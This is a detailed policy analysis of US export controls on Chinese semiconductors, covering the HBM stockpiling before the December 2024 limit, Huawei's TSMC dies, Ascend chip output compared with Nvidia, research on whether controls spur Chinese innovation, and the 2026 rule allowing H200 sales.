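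While CSIS agrees that the controls increased Chinese firms' desire to replace foreign machines, it distinguishes this from their ability to do so. The distinction is useful, but one of CSIS's own examples supports the critics. In 2019 YMTC began a campaign to remove American equipment from its supply chain, with more than 800 people working on it full time. No significant American control applied to YMTC then. It acted because it had seen Washington cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, from American chips in 2018. Controls on one firm can evidently change how another buys its machines. This makes a long delay between the first warning and the final rule especially damaging, because Chinese firms can use the time both to stockpile foreign machines and to develop their own.

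CSIS's figures also stop in 2024. By November 2026, Chinese toolmakers had record orders stretching into 2027 (Li 2026, *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027*). The AI boom explains part of this, as factories everywhere are expanding. But the orders are mostly for etching, deposition, cleaning and electroplating machines. The critics' argument is most convincing for these machines, because Chinese firms already had usable products and mainly needed customers.

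The argument that export controls spur domestic development is less convincing for lithography. Chinese chipmakers have had no legal way to buy an EUV machine since 2019, which is as strong an incentive to build their own as a control can create, and seven years later China has one prototype. Chinese engineers also built immersion scanners while ASML was still selling them to Chinese factories, only about a year after the 2015 plan's target date.

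## High-bandwidth memory and the chips made in Taiwan for Huawei

A chipmaker can use the same scanner for many years, but every AI chip it finishes uses up memory. A control on memory that comes too late to prevent stockpiling can therefore still cause a shortage once the stockpile runs out. Chinese companies bought millions of stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before an American limit took effect at the end of 2024. Huawei also obtained at least two million processor dies, the bare pieces of silicon, from TSMC, although BIS had cut it off from TSMC in 2020. Much of Huawei's AI chip production in 2024 and 2025 depended on these two stocks.

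### What the memory does

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025, combines two processor dies with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. To make a stack, a memory company grinds memory dies thin, piles them up and connects them through copper-filled holes in the silicon. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, explains that a packaging company then places the stacks beside the processor on a base with thousands of fine wires. Ordinary memory sits further away on a circuit board and has far fewer connections.

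The 910C reads its memory at about 3,200 gigabytes a second. If it runs a model with 70 gigabytes of parameters for one user, it can write at most

3,200 / 70 ≈ 46 tokens a second.

With ordinary memory at 25 gigabytes a second, each token would take 70 / 25 = 2.8 seconds, and the processor would be idle for nearly all of that time. But HBM makes up roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip, according to an estimate in CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*.

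### Two years without a limit

Memory companies have sold HBM since 2015, but the American rules of 2022 and 2023 concentrated on processors and did very little to stop Chinese firms from buying the memory separately. This was probably because separate memory is useful only to a company that can also get processors. In October 2022 officials had reason to think they had prevented that, since Huawei had lost access to TSMC and SMIC was losing its American machines. A limit on HBM would also have been pointless without South Korea's cooperation, because the country's two suppliers had 91% of the market in 2023.

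This reasoning failed in August 2023, when Huawei's new phone showed that SMIC could make decent processors. Two months later, according to a later rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), BIS told foundries to be suspicious of any chip that combined HBM with more than 50 billion transistors, because it was probably a restricted AI chip. So officials regarded HBM as a sign of an AI chip by October 2023 at the latest, but they took another fourteen months to limit its sale.

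Chinese buyers also had months of warning. Bloomberg reported the plan in August 2024, BIS announced the limit on 2 December, and sellers had until 31 December to comply. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* compares this to a government that debates a surprise attack and compromises on "attacking without the surprise".

BIS set the limit at 3.3 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of the stack. A stack that covers about 110 square millimetres, a typical size, crosses it at

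3.3 × 110 = 363 gigabytes a second.

The memory stacks in a 910C are HBM2E and run at about 400 gigabytes per second each, which puts them over the limit. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), describes the limit as covering only memory more advanced than HBM2E. CSIS counts HBM2E as banned, and the arithmetic supports CSIS. Chinese firms can still buy the generation before HBM2E, but only directly from the maker and not for use in AI chips.

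### Thirteen million stacks

Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks of HBM, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them. It had failed to win much business from Western AI chip designers, so it was keen to sell to Chinese ones. Seven million of its stacks left for China in the month between the announcement and enforcement of the limit.

That month of grace was costly. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the stockpile, or 10.4 million stacks, went to Huawei. Its figures imply that Huawei used about 7.6 million of them between late 2024 and the end of 2025, or around 550,000 a month. At that rate, 80% of the seven million stacks from December would last Huawei about ten months. If BIS had enforced the limit on the day it announced it, Huawei might have run short in the second half of 2025. (The true difference is probably smaller, since buyers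 who expected no grace period would have bought more in the autumn.)

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected the stockpile to run out by the end of that year. Epoch AI's figures leave Huawei with about 2.8 million stacks in January 2026. If a fifth of chips fail in packaging, this is enough for

2.8 million / 8 × 0.8 = 280,000

more 910Cs, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use it all during 2026. So the limit probably began to cause a serious shortage between one and two years after BIS announced it.

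Some memory also reached China after the deadline. SemiAnalysis alleges that intermediaries shipped Samsung's HBM to China attached to chips that did not work, using the exemption for packaged memory. Patel and colleagues think this trade stopped after they exposed it in early 2025. Epoch AI guesses that the memory smuggled in 2025 was enough for about 150,000 Ascend chips, but it calls its smuggling estimates highly speculative.

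### The dies from TSMC

Huawei also needed processors, and SMIC was still struggling to make them. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC's 7-nanometre wafers in 2024 through another company, Sophgo. CSIS says the shipments violated American export controls. An unnamed Taiwanese official told the New York Times that the chips had ended up with Huawei.

BIS's October 2023 advice was little help against this kind of order. A foundry that makes only the dies may never see the memory, because another company adds it later. The foundry also has to trust what the customer says about the finished chip.

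Estimates of the number of dies differ by nearly half. Early in 2025, CSIS cited government officials as saying there were more than 2 million. That September, Patel and colleagues put the number at more than 2.9 million. Neither explains the difference, but they relied on different evidence, and both could be right because both figures are minimums. One may also have included the faulty dies found on any wafer while the other left them out.

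A rough calculation shows that both figures are plausible. Assuming TSMC charged $10,000 a wafer, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers. CSIS estimates that a wafer holds about 80 Ascend dies, so Huawei would have received 4 million dies, including defective ones. Half of them would have had to work to match CSIS's figure, and 73% to match SemiAnalysis's.

Industry sources told CSIS that about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging. With two dies in each chip, 2 million dies would yield about 750,000 working chips, and 2.9 million would yield nearly 1.1 million. The memory stockpile was enough for about 1.2 million at the same failure rate, so Huawei had roughly matching amounts of dies and memory. SMIC could supply more dies, but no Chinese company could yet supply much HBM. Patel and colleagues thought SMIC could make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million of the smaller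 910Bs, but that Huawei would lack the memory to finish them all.

### The foundry rule of January 2025

BIS issued a rule against disguised orders on 16 January 2025 and required compliance from 31 January. By then Huawei already had its dies.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave several reasons why foundries could not police their customers under the old rules. Customers could lie about a chip's performance. Contracts could stop a foundry from studying the design, and performance is hard to judge from a design file. BIS had also found that some chips exceeded its performance limit with fewer than 50 billion transistors, the threshold for its warning sign.

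The foundry rule reverses the burden of proof. BIS now presumes that any processor made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process, or a finer one, is a restricted data-centre chip, wherever in the world the foundry is sending it. A foundry can overcome the presumption in three ways:

- The designer is on a list of approved companies, which began with 33 names including Apple and Nvidia. A designer from Taiwan or certain friendly countries can also qualify if it has no Chinese parent and lets the foundry report its orders to BIS. From April 2026 such designers also had to apply for approval.
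- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other restricted countries, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company approved by BIS makes the same attestation. The first list had 24 companies.

The transistor limit rises in later years for chips without HBM. To get the count, the foundry multiplies the area of the die by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre, so it doesn't have to rely on the customer. An Ascend die covers about 666 square millimetres. At roughly 90 million transistors per square millimetre, a typical figure for TSMC's 7-nanometre process, it counts as having

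666 × 90 million ≈ 60 billion

transistors, twice the limit. A phone processor of 100 square millimetres made with the same process would count as having 9 billion and pass easily. Because the rule exempts so much ordinary business, BIS expected it to produce only 375 more licence applications a year.

The list of approved designers is an obvious weak point. CSIS warned that one of them might be tempted to place orders on Huawei's behalf. Patel and colleagues believed in September 2025 that Huawei was still using shell companies to get networking chips and server processors from TSMC.

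Huawei's next AI chip, the Ascend 950, suggests that the company no longer relies on TSMC for its largest dies. Epoch AI reports that Huawei cut the size of each processor die from about 665 square millimetres to about 400. Huawei probably did this because it now depends much more on SMIC, where a large die has a high chance of containing a defect.

The rule came fifteen months after BIS first warned foundries about false descriptions. Such a presumption in October 2023 would probably have stopped the Sophgo orders, since anyone could have calculated the size and density of an Ascend die by then.

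### How Huawei coped in 2026

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascend chips in 2026 unless it got more foreign memory. They expected Chinese HBM to be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million chips, with memory from these sources:

| Memory | Ascend chips in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Slower memory instead of HBM | 750,000 | 50% |
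| The stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 29% |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 16% |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 5% |

If Epoch AI is right, SemiAnalysis was close on Chinese HBM but much too low on the total, mainly because Huawei designed a chip, the Ascend 950PR, that doesn't need HBM. It has as much memory as the 910C but reads it at half the speed. Huawei sells it for the first stage of a model's work, reading the user's prompt. At that stage a chip does a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data it fetches, so slow memory matters less.

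Huawei designed the 950DT for the second stage, writing the answer. The chip uses HiZQ 2.0, Huawei's own type of HBM, which runs at 4 terabytes a second. Huawei designed this memory, but Epoch AI expects the supply to come from two Chinese makers, CXMT and the smaller XMC, and from smugglers. It also expects the first units to have 96 gigabytes instead of the advertised 144, because CXMT is better able to make stacks of eight layers than of twelve.

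Prices also point to a shortage. Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reported sharp increases in September. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) put Huawei's asking price for a 950DT at more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), up 20–50% from two months earlier. Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000, at which the 950DT would match Nvidia's B300 in memory speed per dollar, but at $37,000 it offers only about half as much.

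The American limit can't explain all of this, because memory was scarce everywhere in 2026. 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价* reports that the price of the 950PR rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000. That is an increase of at least a third for a chip that probably contains no HBM. The price of the 910C, which does contain HBM, rose by a little over a fifth.

Black-market prices show the export control's effect more clearly. Chinese chipmakers pay several times more for HBM from unofficial channels, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). The worldwide shortage raises prices for legal buyers too, so most of the difference must come from the control and the risk of violating it.

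Beijing's behaviour in the 2025 trade talks fits this explanation. Patel and colleagues report that Beijing asked Washington to relax the limits on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. This is weaker evidence than the prices, because Chinese negotiators might have asked only for what they thought they could get.

### How soon China can make its own

No Chinese company was making HBM3E in volume by November 2026. HBM3E earned the leading memory makers most of their HBM revenue that year. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported in August that CXMT had begun producing it in small quantities. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* suggested that mass production could follow in 2027.

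In late October Reuters reported that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and planned limited production within two months. Only 20–30% of its output was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. CXMT would therefore need 2.3 to 3.5 times as many wafers as SK Hynix to make the same number of good stacks. One person who knew of the tests said the memory performed more like HBM3, the previous generation. CXMT was going ahead anyway because Chinese chip designers were so short of memory.

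Low yields can improve quickly, because small gains in each layer add up. Suppose that a stack has eight layers and that one bad layer ruins it. If each layer succeeds 85% of the time, the share of good stacks is

0.85^8 ≈ 27%.

If each layer succeeds 96% of the time, it is

0.96^8 ≈ 72%.

These are invented figures, but they show how a moderate improvement in each layer could take CXMT from its present yield to SK Hynix's.

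CXMT also has a lot of capacity it could convert to HBM. It is the world's fourth-largest maker of conventional memory, with 10% of global revenue in the second quarter of 2026. SemiAnalysis, as cited by Epoch AI, estimates that CXMT was starting 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and will reach 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 by 2028. In an optimistic case for the end of 2030, Epoch AI supposes that Chinese makers together devote 600,000 wafers a month to HBM, about 18 times as many as at the end of 2026.

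If CXMT keeps to this schedule, the shortage will ease within a few years. Epoch AI calls HBM the main limit on Huawei's production in the near term. It estimates that Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese makers supply to Huawei. It expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028, and the weakness of Huawei's processors to become a growing part of the problem. The memory limit would then have been strongest for about two years. If BIS had acted in October 2023, the shortage might have started at least a year earlier, when CXMT was further from making its own HBM.

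Whether CXMT can grow this fast depends partly on its machines. The December 2024 rules covered some of the equipment for making HBM, but BIS first defined advanced memory using a theoretical model that didn't match what factories produce. Six weeks later, it had to widen the definition to cover factories it had missed. Patel and colleagues say that CXMT bought years' worth of machines in 2024 because it expected BIS to put it on the Entity List. BIS had not listed CXMT by September 2025, and Japanese suppliers could still sell it the machines that etch the holes through the silicon.

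## Huawei's Ascend chips and China's own output

A limit on AI chips becomes too strict once Chinese factories mass-produce equivalent chips. Huawei will probably be the first company to do so, since it accounts for about 80% of the AI computing power China produces. News reports in 2026 differed widely on how close Huawei was, partly because they measured different things.

### Five measures of progress

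A chip industry can do well on some of these measures and badly on others:

- A working sample proves that engineers can make the product at all.
- Volume production means that a factory can make it in large numbers, month after month.
- Yield, the share of chips that work, largely determines what each one costs.
- Performance per chip determines how many chips a job needs, and so how much electricity and networking.
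- Total computing power is the number of chips multiplied by the performance of each.

Total computing power matters most for national AI capacity. The American limit, however, applies to individual chips, and by that measure it already looks too strict. Huawei's main AI chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, does about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is

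1,000 × 8 = 8,000.

US rules require an export licence for chips with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more. Chinese companies can buy a domestic chip that exceeds this limit, and so is more powerful than any Nvidia may sell them without a licence, but they may not be able to buy enough of them.

### Epoch AI's estimate

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated how much AI computing power, in H100-equivalents, Huawei and Nvidia would each produce that year.

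| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips made in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Average H100-equivalents per chip | 0.59 | 3.9 |
| Total H100-equivalents | 0.88 million | 23 million |

Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and each is about seven times as powerful. Nvidia's B300 does 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations a second, and Huawei's Ascend 950 does 2,000 trillion. In total, the chips Nvidia makes have roughly 25 times the computing power of Huawei's.

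Epoch AI expects 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026. Each has about half the computing power of an H100, so together they come to about 540,000 H100-equivalents. The 430,000 older 910Cs, at about 0.79 H100-equivalents each, add another 340,000. The 950 is weaker than the 910C on this measure because Huawei shrank the dies to suit SMIC.

In its estimate, Epoch AI treats memory as the limit on Huawei's production, so it mostly counts memory stacks and assumes that SMIC can supply enough processor dies. For the 750,000 chips that don't need high-bandwidth memory, half of the total, it relies on a press report of Huawei's plans. It also assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's high-bandwidth memory in 2026, falling to 65% by 2028 as Cambricon, Baidu, Alibaba and other Chinese designers compete for it.

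None of this seems likely to overturn the result. Even at the top of Epoch AI's range, Huawei produces only 6% as much computing power as Nvidia. Adding the other Chinese designers would raise the central estimate from just under 4% to about 5%. The comparison also leaves out Nvidia's American competitors, although Nvidia sells to the whole world and not only to American companies.

H100-equivalents probably overstate the usable computing power of Huawei's chips, because they measure what a chip could do if it were always busy. Huawei's CANN software is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, so Huawei's chips spend more time idle. The 950DT also offers 3.4 times less computing power per dollar than Nvidia's B300 at the price Epoch AI assumed, and more than six times less at September's asking price.

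### Four years behind until 2030

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), a summary of Epoch AI's research, forecasts that Huawei will stay around four years behind Nvidia in both chip performance and total output until 2030. The longer version puts the performance gap at three to four years.

The forecast depends mainly on how densely each foundry can pack transistors. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits 224 million. SMIC's next process should fit about 20% more, but TSMC is improving too, so Epoch AI expects the twofold gap to last. It assumes China won't have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

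A constant delay in years is compatible with the sevenfold gap. If Nvidia's best chips double in computing power every 17 months, the rate that Del Sozzo and colleagues found, a company four years behind has chips that are weaker by a factor of

2^(48/17) ≈ 7.

The gap of seven will change, because both companies' chips improve in jumps. Epoch AI expects it to reach about 17.5 in 2027, when Nvidia's next chips arrive.

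Total output is harder to forecast, because Huawei will use up its foreign memory. If Huawei had to rely only on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, the gap would be Nvidia's advantage in usable memory multiplied by its advantage in computing per gigabyte:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100.

Huawei would then produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, hardly more than in 2026, when it still had a stockpile. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for Chinese memory, Huawei produces 12–18 million in 2030. That would be a huge increase in two years, but still less than Nvidia produces in 2026.

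### The Council on Foreign Relations estimate

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 paper by McGuire for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, had reached a similar conclusion. Its median case has Huawei making 400,000 AI chips in 2025, 1 million in 2026 and 2 million in 2027, and its high case doubles each number. The paper puts Nvidia's output at 4.5 million chips in 2025, growing 50% each year after that.

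In the high case, Huawei's output falls from about 5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In the median case, it starts below 3% and falls to 1%. McGuire concludes that the controls are working and that Washington should keep them.

The high case was meant to be very generous to Huawei, since it assumed twice as many chips in 2025 as the highest public estimate. Yet Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei did make 800,000 that year. McGuire's median may have been only half the true number, which is a reason to be careful with any count of Chinese chips. Doubling a 2% share gives only 4%, so the error would hardly affect the conclusion.

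The two estimates aren't fully independent, since both rely on the companies' published plans. If Nvidia is late or Huawei early, both will be wrong in the same direction. Both counts for 2025 also include chips built from Huawei's stock of TSMC dies, so they are a poor measure of what China could make by itself.

McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers found a 910C performed about 60% as well as an H100 in practice, below the 79% its specifications imply.

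### Huawei's accelerated plans

On 17 September 2026, Huawei moved up the release dates of two Ascend chips. The 960DT is now due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, and the 960PR in the third quarter, one quarter earlier, according to *华为全联接大会* (董, 2026), a report from the company's annual conference. The 960PR will also be twice as fast at 4-bit arithmetic as Huawei had previously indicated, according to *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026).

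Part of this gain comes from redesigning the chip for low-precision numbers, which lets it do more calculations with the same silicon. Many AI models can use such numbers, but the redesign won't help as much with work that needs higher precision. Somala and Bye put the planned improvement at sevenfold over two generations. A sevenfold gain over the Ascend 950 would give the 970 about 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second in late 2028, slightly more than Nvidia's B300. The B300 went on sale in 2025, so Huawei would be about three years behind on this measure.

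Launching a chip earlier doesn't give Huawei more memory. A better chip can do more computing with each stack of scarce memory, but Huawei admitted at a conference that it couldn't make enough chips to meet demand (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

### Very large systems

Huawei also makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Nvidia's standard system joins 72 chips in one rack, while Huawei's CloudMatrix joins 384 across 16 racks. Huawei announced a system of 8,192 Ascend 950 chips and one of 15,488 Ascend 960 chips.

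Huawei has so far shown smaller systems. The Ascend 950 system on display in July 2026 had 1,024 chips, although Huawei still planned to sell the full version by the end of the year. The new Ascend 960 system holds up to 4,096 chips, according to *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* (董 and 白, 2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua. The system goes on sale in the second half of 2027.

On paper, 1,024 Ascend 950s do about twice as many 4-bit operations as 72 B300s, but that takes 14 times as many chips. Every chip in Nvidia's rack can exchange data with any other at full speed. Epoch AI explains that Huawei can't do this with thousands of chips, so it connects them in layers, and data travelling between distant chips may have to queue. The system works well if engineers can keep most of the traffic between nearby chips. Huawei hasn't published measurements showing how often they succeed.

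Reports put the number of systems Huawei has installed at more than 1,000, but they differ on which systems that includes. 董 applies the figure to the new Ascend 950 systems, 董 and 白 to the whole Ascend series, and TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) to the older 910C systems. A thousand systems with 1,024 Ascend 950s each would need 1.02 million chips, almost as many as Epoch AI expects for the whole year. A thousand with 384 of the 910Cs each would need 384,000, well within the 610,000 that Epoch AI thinks Huawei had made by the end of 2025. TechNode's version is therefore the most plausible, and most of those systems probably contain Taiwanese dies and Korean memory.

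### Stacking circuits

Huawei's long-term plan is to stack two layers of circuits, a design it calls LogicFolding. This could nearly double the number of transistors per square millimetre without better lithography. It also shortens some connections inside the chip, which saves power and lets the chip run faster.

Huawei is stacking circuits in its phone processors first. It reports that its first stacked phone processor, from 2026, has 54% more transistors per square millimetre than the previous one and uses 41% less power. The first stacked Ascend chip isn't due until 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack its own, denser circuits in 2028.

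Phone processors are much easier to stack because they are small. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of phone dies of 137 square millimetres work. With the same density of defects, the share of working dies at 800 square millimetres, about the largest size a factory can print, would be

0.7^(800/137) ≈ 12%.

If a factory bonds two dies without testing them first, both will work in 49% of pairs of phone dies but in less than 2% of pairs of large dies. Testing each die before bonding would avoid much of this loss, and some bonding machines allow it. Heat would still be a problem, because an AI chip uses hundreds of watts while a phone processor uses perhaps ten.

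The export controls do not cover most of the machines for stacking two layers. Besi, a leading maker of bonding machines, made 45% of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of that year. These public figures give Washington about four years' warning before Huawei plans to use the technique in an AI chip. The case for acting early is stronger than it was for most earlier controls, although Naura has already announced a Chinese bonding machine.

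### Training models on Chinese chips

DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia. But Huawei reported in May 2025 that it had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a language model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascend chips. In January 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-Image, an image generator, and said it had trained the model entirely on Huawei hardware.

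These models show that Chinese hardware and software can complete a large training run, but not what the run cost, how often it broke down, or whether enough chips exist for a dozen companies to do the same. Huawei and Zhipu also had reasons other than performance to use Ascend, since Huawei sells the chips and the US government had put Zhipu on the Entity List. Epoch AI finds that Chinese AI companies are using more domestic chips but still choose Nvidia's when they can get them. A model trained entirely on Chinese-branded chips may also depend on dies made by Taiwan's TSMC.

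### Did the controls cause the progress?

Critics say of chips, as they do of chipmaking machines, that the controls sped up the switch to Chinese products by giving Chinese suppliers customers. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* adds that the controls united Chinese companies and research institutes behind self-reliance, a goal many of them had been less committed to than Beijing was. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* notes that Huawei executives openly acknowledge the part American policy played.

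Software is a plausible example. Nvidia's software improved over many years because demanding customers kept finding faults in it. As the controls push more Chinese AI companies onto Ascend, Huawei gets customers who will find the faults in CANN, its software for those chips.

The usual reply is that Beijing's chip programme began before the controls. The Cipher Brief cites an industry estimate of well over $150 billion for the programme between 2014 and 2030. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Researcher* (2024), CSIS argued that year that even lifting the controls wouldn't persuade China to stop replacing American chipmaking equipment.

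That reply doesn't settle the question. China may be unwilling to turn back now because the controls convinced it not to rely on American suppliers. We also can't tell from a programme's 2014 start date how fast it would have gone without the controls. To estimate that, researchers need to compare Chinese firms that lost access to American goods with similar firms that didn't.

### What studies of Chinese firms found

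The clearest evidence that controls encourage innovation comes from a 2007 US rule that restricted exports to China of goods that could help its military. BIS had planned to cover 77 categories of goods but dropped 18 before the rule took effect. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses data from 2001 to 2013 to compare Chinese firms that had imported goods in the 59 restricted categories with firms that had imported only those in the 18 dropped categories.

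Firms that had relied on the restricted goods raised their research spending by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%, relative to the comparison group. Their Chinese suppliers of these goods more than quadrupled their patent applications in related technologies.

The design is good because BIS had considered restricting both groups of goods. But BIS chose the 18 after looking at how useful each product was to the military, how much of it American firms exported, and whether China could buy it elsewhere. So firms in the two groups may already have been on different paths, although Liu and colleagues control for earlier growth and research spending.

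Studies of the Entity List give more mixed results. *Technological Decoupling?*, a 2024 World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, compares firms that BIS listed between 2013 and 2019 with similar unlisted ones. Listing reduced a firm's patent applications by 9.9%, or 14.0% after adjusting for quality. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors.

Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, also matched listed firms with unlisted ones from 2015 to 2022 and found no increase in research spending. By contrast, *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* found that listing raised research intensity by 16.58% the following year among publicly traded manufacturers.

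Research intensity usually means research spending as a share of revenue, so it can rise because revenue falls. If a firm's revenue drops by 14% and its research budget stays the same, its research intensity rises by

1 / 0.86 − 1 ≈ 16%.

Such a fall is quite possible. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, used data on public and private firms from 2012 to 2024 and found that listing cut revenue by 58% and employment by 33%. They couldn't see whether listed firms had moved business to new companies, so the true losses may be smaller. They cite several studies in which listing increased innovation.

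Some of the disagreement disappears if one separates the firms that lose American goods from the firms that could replace them. Cao and colleagues found that listed firms patented less, but that Chinese firms in fields supplying technology to the sanctioned fields patented slightly more. Liu and colleagues found their largest effect among suppliers. Huawei belongs to both groups. Losing TSMC and American software in 2020 hurt it, but after October 2022 it became the obvious supplier for Chinese companies that could no longer buy Nvidia's best chips.

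But patents are a poor guide to how many chips Huawei can make. Huawei is mainly short of memory and advanced machines, and many Chinese factories first replaced American machines with other foreign ones. *Throwing sand in the chips*, a European Commission working paper by Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), compared monthly trade in restricted and unrestricted products up to August 2024. It found that the American controls cut American chip exports to China by 21%, while exports of chipmaking equipment from other producing countries rose by 66.2%. Bonnet and colleagues think Beijing's long-planned industrial policy probably explains the growth in Chinese chip production over the period.

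Two further studies cover innovation more broadly. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that American applications for Chinese patents fell by 12–40% in restricted fields, while applications by Chinese inventors did not change significantly. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted towards methods that need less computing power. That shift would help Chinese companies get more from Huawei's chips, but it could have other causes, such as the rising cost of AI worldwide.

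Together, the studies make it likely that the controls led Chinese suppliers to increase their efforts. They don't show how much the October 2022 rule increased Huawei's output, which none of them measures directly.

### The September 2026 report on China's weak points

In September 2026 the technology site TechRadar reported in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* that the controls had helped China remove weak points in its supply chain. Its evidence was the bank Morgan Stanley's analysis, published earlier by the South China Morning Post, of 229 companies that went public on Shanghai's STAR Market between 2022 and 2026. About one in five of those listing in 2026 worked on a technology for which China depends on foreigners, up from fewer than one in ten in 2022. Of the 21 such companies in 2026, 19 were connected with chips.

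These numbers show that more of the companies raising money on the STAR Market are trying to replace foreign technology. They don't show that the controls caused the change, because TechRadar describes no comparison group. The exchange is also part of Beijing's drive for self-reliance (Zhang, 2026, *Star Market at 7*), so it isn't a neutral sample of Chinese business.

Chinese regulators also influence which companies can list. They tightened their reviews in March 2024, and new listings in Shanghai and Shenzhen fell from 235 in 2023 to 78 in 2024, according to S&P Global. If the stricter reviews favoured chip companies, their share of new listings would have risen even without American controls.

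A listing also doesn't mean a company has solved the problem it is working on. TechRadar suggests that China may no longer need American hardware, which is hard to reconcile with Huawei's shortage of chips. A better test would track these companies' sales and compare them with the sales of Chinese firms replacing foreign products that Washington never restricted.

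## Selling the H20 and H200 to slow China's switch to its own chips

When the Trump administration reopened sales of Nvidia's H20 in July 2025, it argued that this might win back some of the customers that export controls had driven to Chinese chipmakers. In December it extended the policy to the much more powerful H200. BIS later approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese companies, but probably no more than 100,000 H200s had reached mainland China by late October 2026, largely because Beijing kept the rest out.

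### From the H20 to the H200

When the administration asked the public for ideas on its AI strategy in March 2025, no major technology company proposed giving China leading American AI hardware, according to Phenomenal World (2025). In July, only three months after requiring a licence for the H20, the administration said it would allow sales to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that China would get Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that the aim was to make Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

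Security experts and former officials from Trump's first term wrote to Lutnick that the decision endangered the American lead in AI. Other critics assumed that the administration wanted concessions from Beijing in the coming trade talks. If so, it would have to be willing to stop selling the chips later on, whereas keeping China dependent on them would require continued sales.

The Chinese government did not welcome the chips. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, which Nvidia denied. In the quarter ending that October, when sales were allowed again, Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s, roughly 1% of its H20 sales in the quarter when the licence requirement began.

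On 8 December 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a better chip than the H20.

### The rule of 15 January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect five weeks later. An American chip now qualifies for case-by-case review if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Chips that reach either limit still face a presumption of denial.

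| Chip | TPP | Memory speed (GB/s) | Licensing policy for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,920 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B300 | about 54,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The MI325X is only 0.4% below the first limit, so BIS probably drew the line just above it. The rule also sets conditions on each sale:

- Sales of a chip to China may total no more than half of that chip's sales to American customers for use in the United States.
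- The exporter must certify that the sales won't delay any American order for its advanced chips, or take up foundry capacity that those orders need.
- Military and intelligence users may not have the chips or use them remotely. A buyer that rents out computing power must screen its customers.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, so BIS doesn't have to rely on the maker's own figures.

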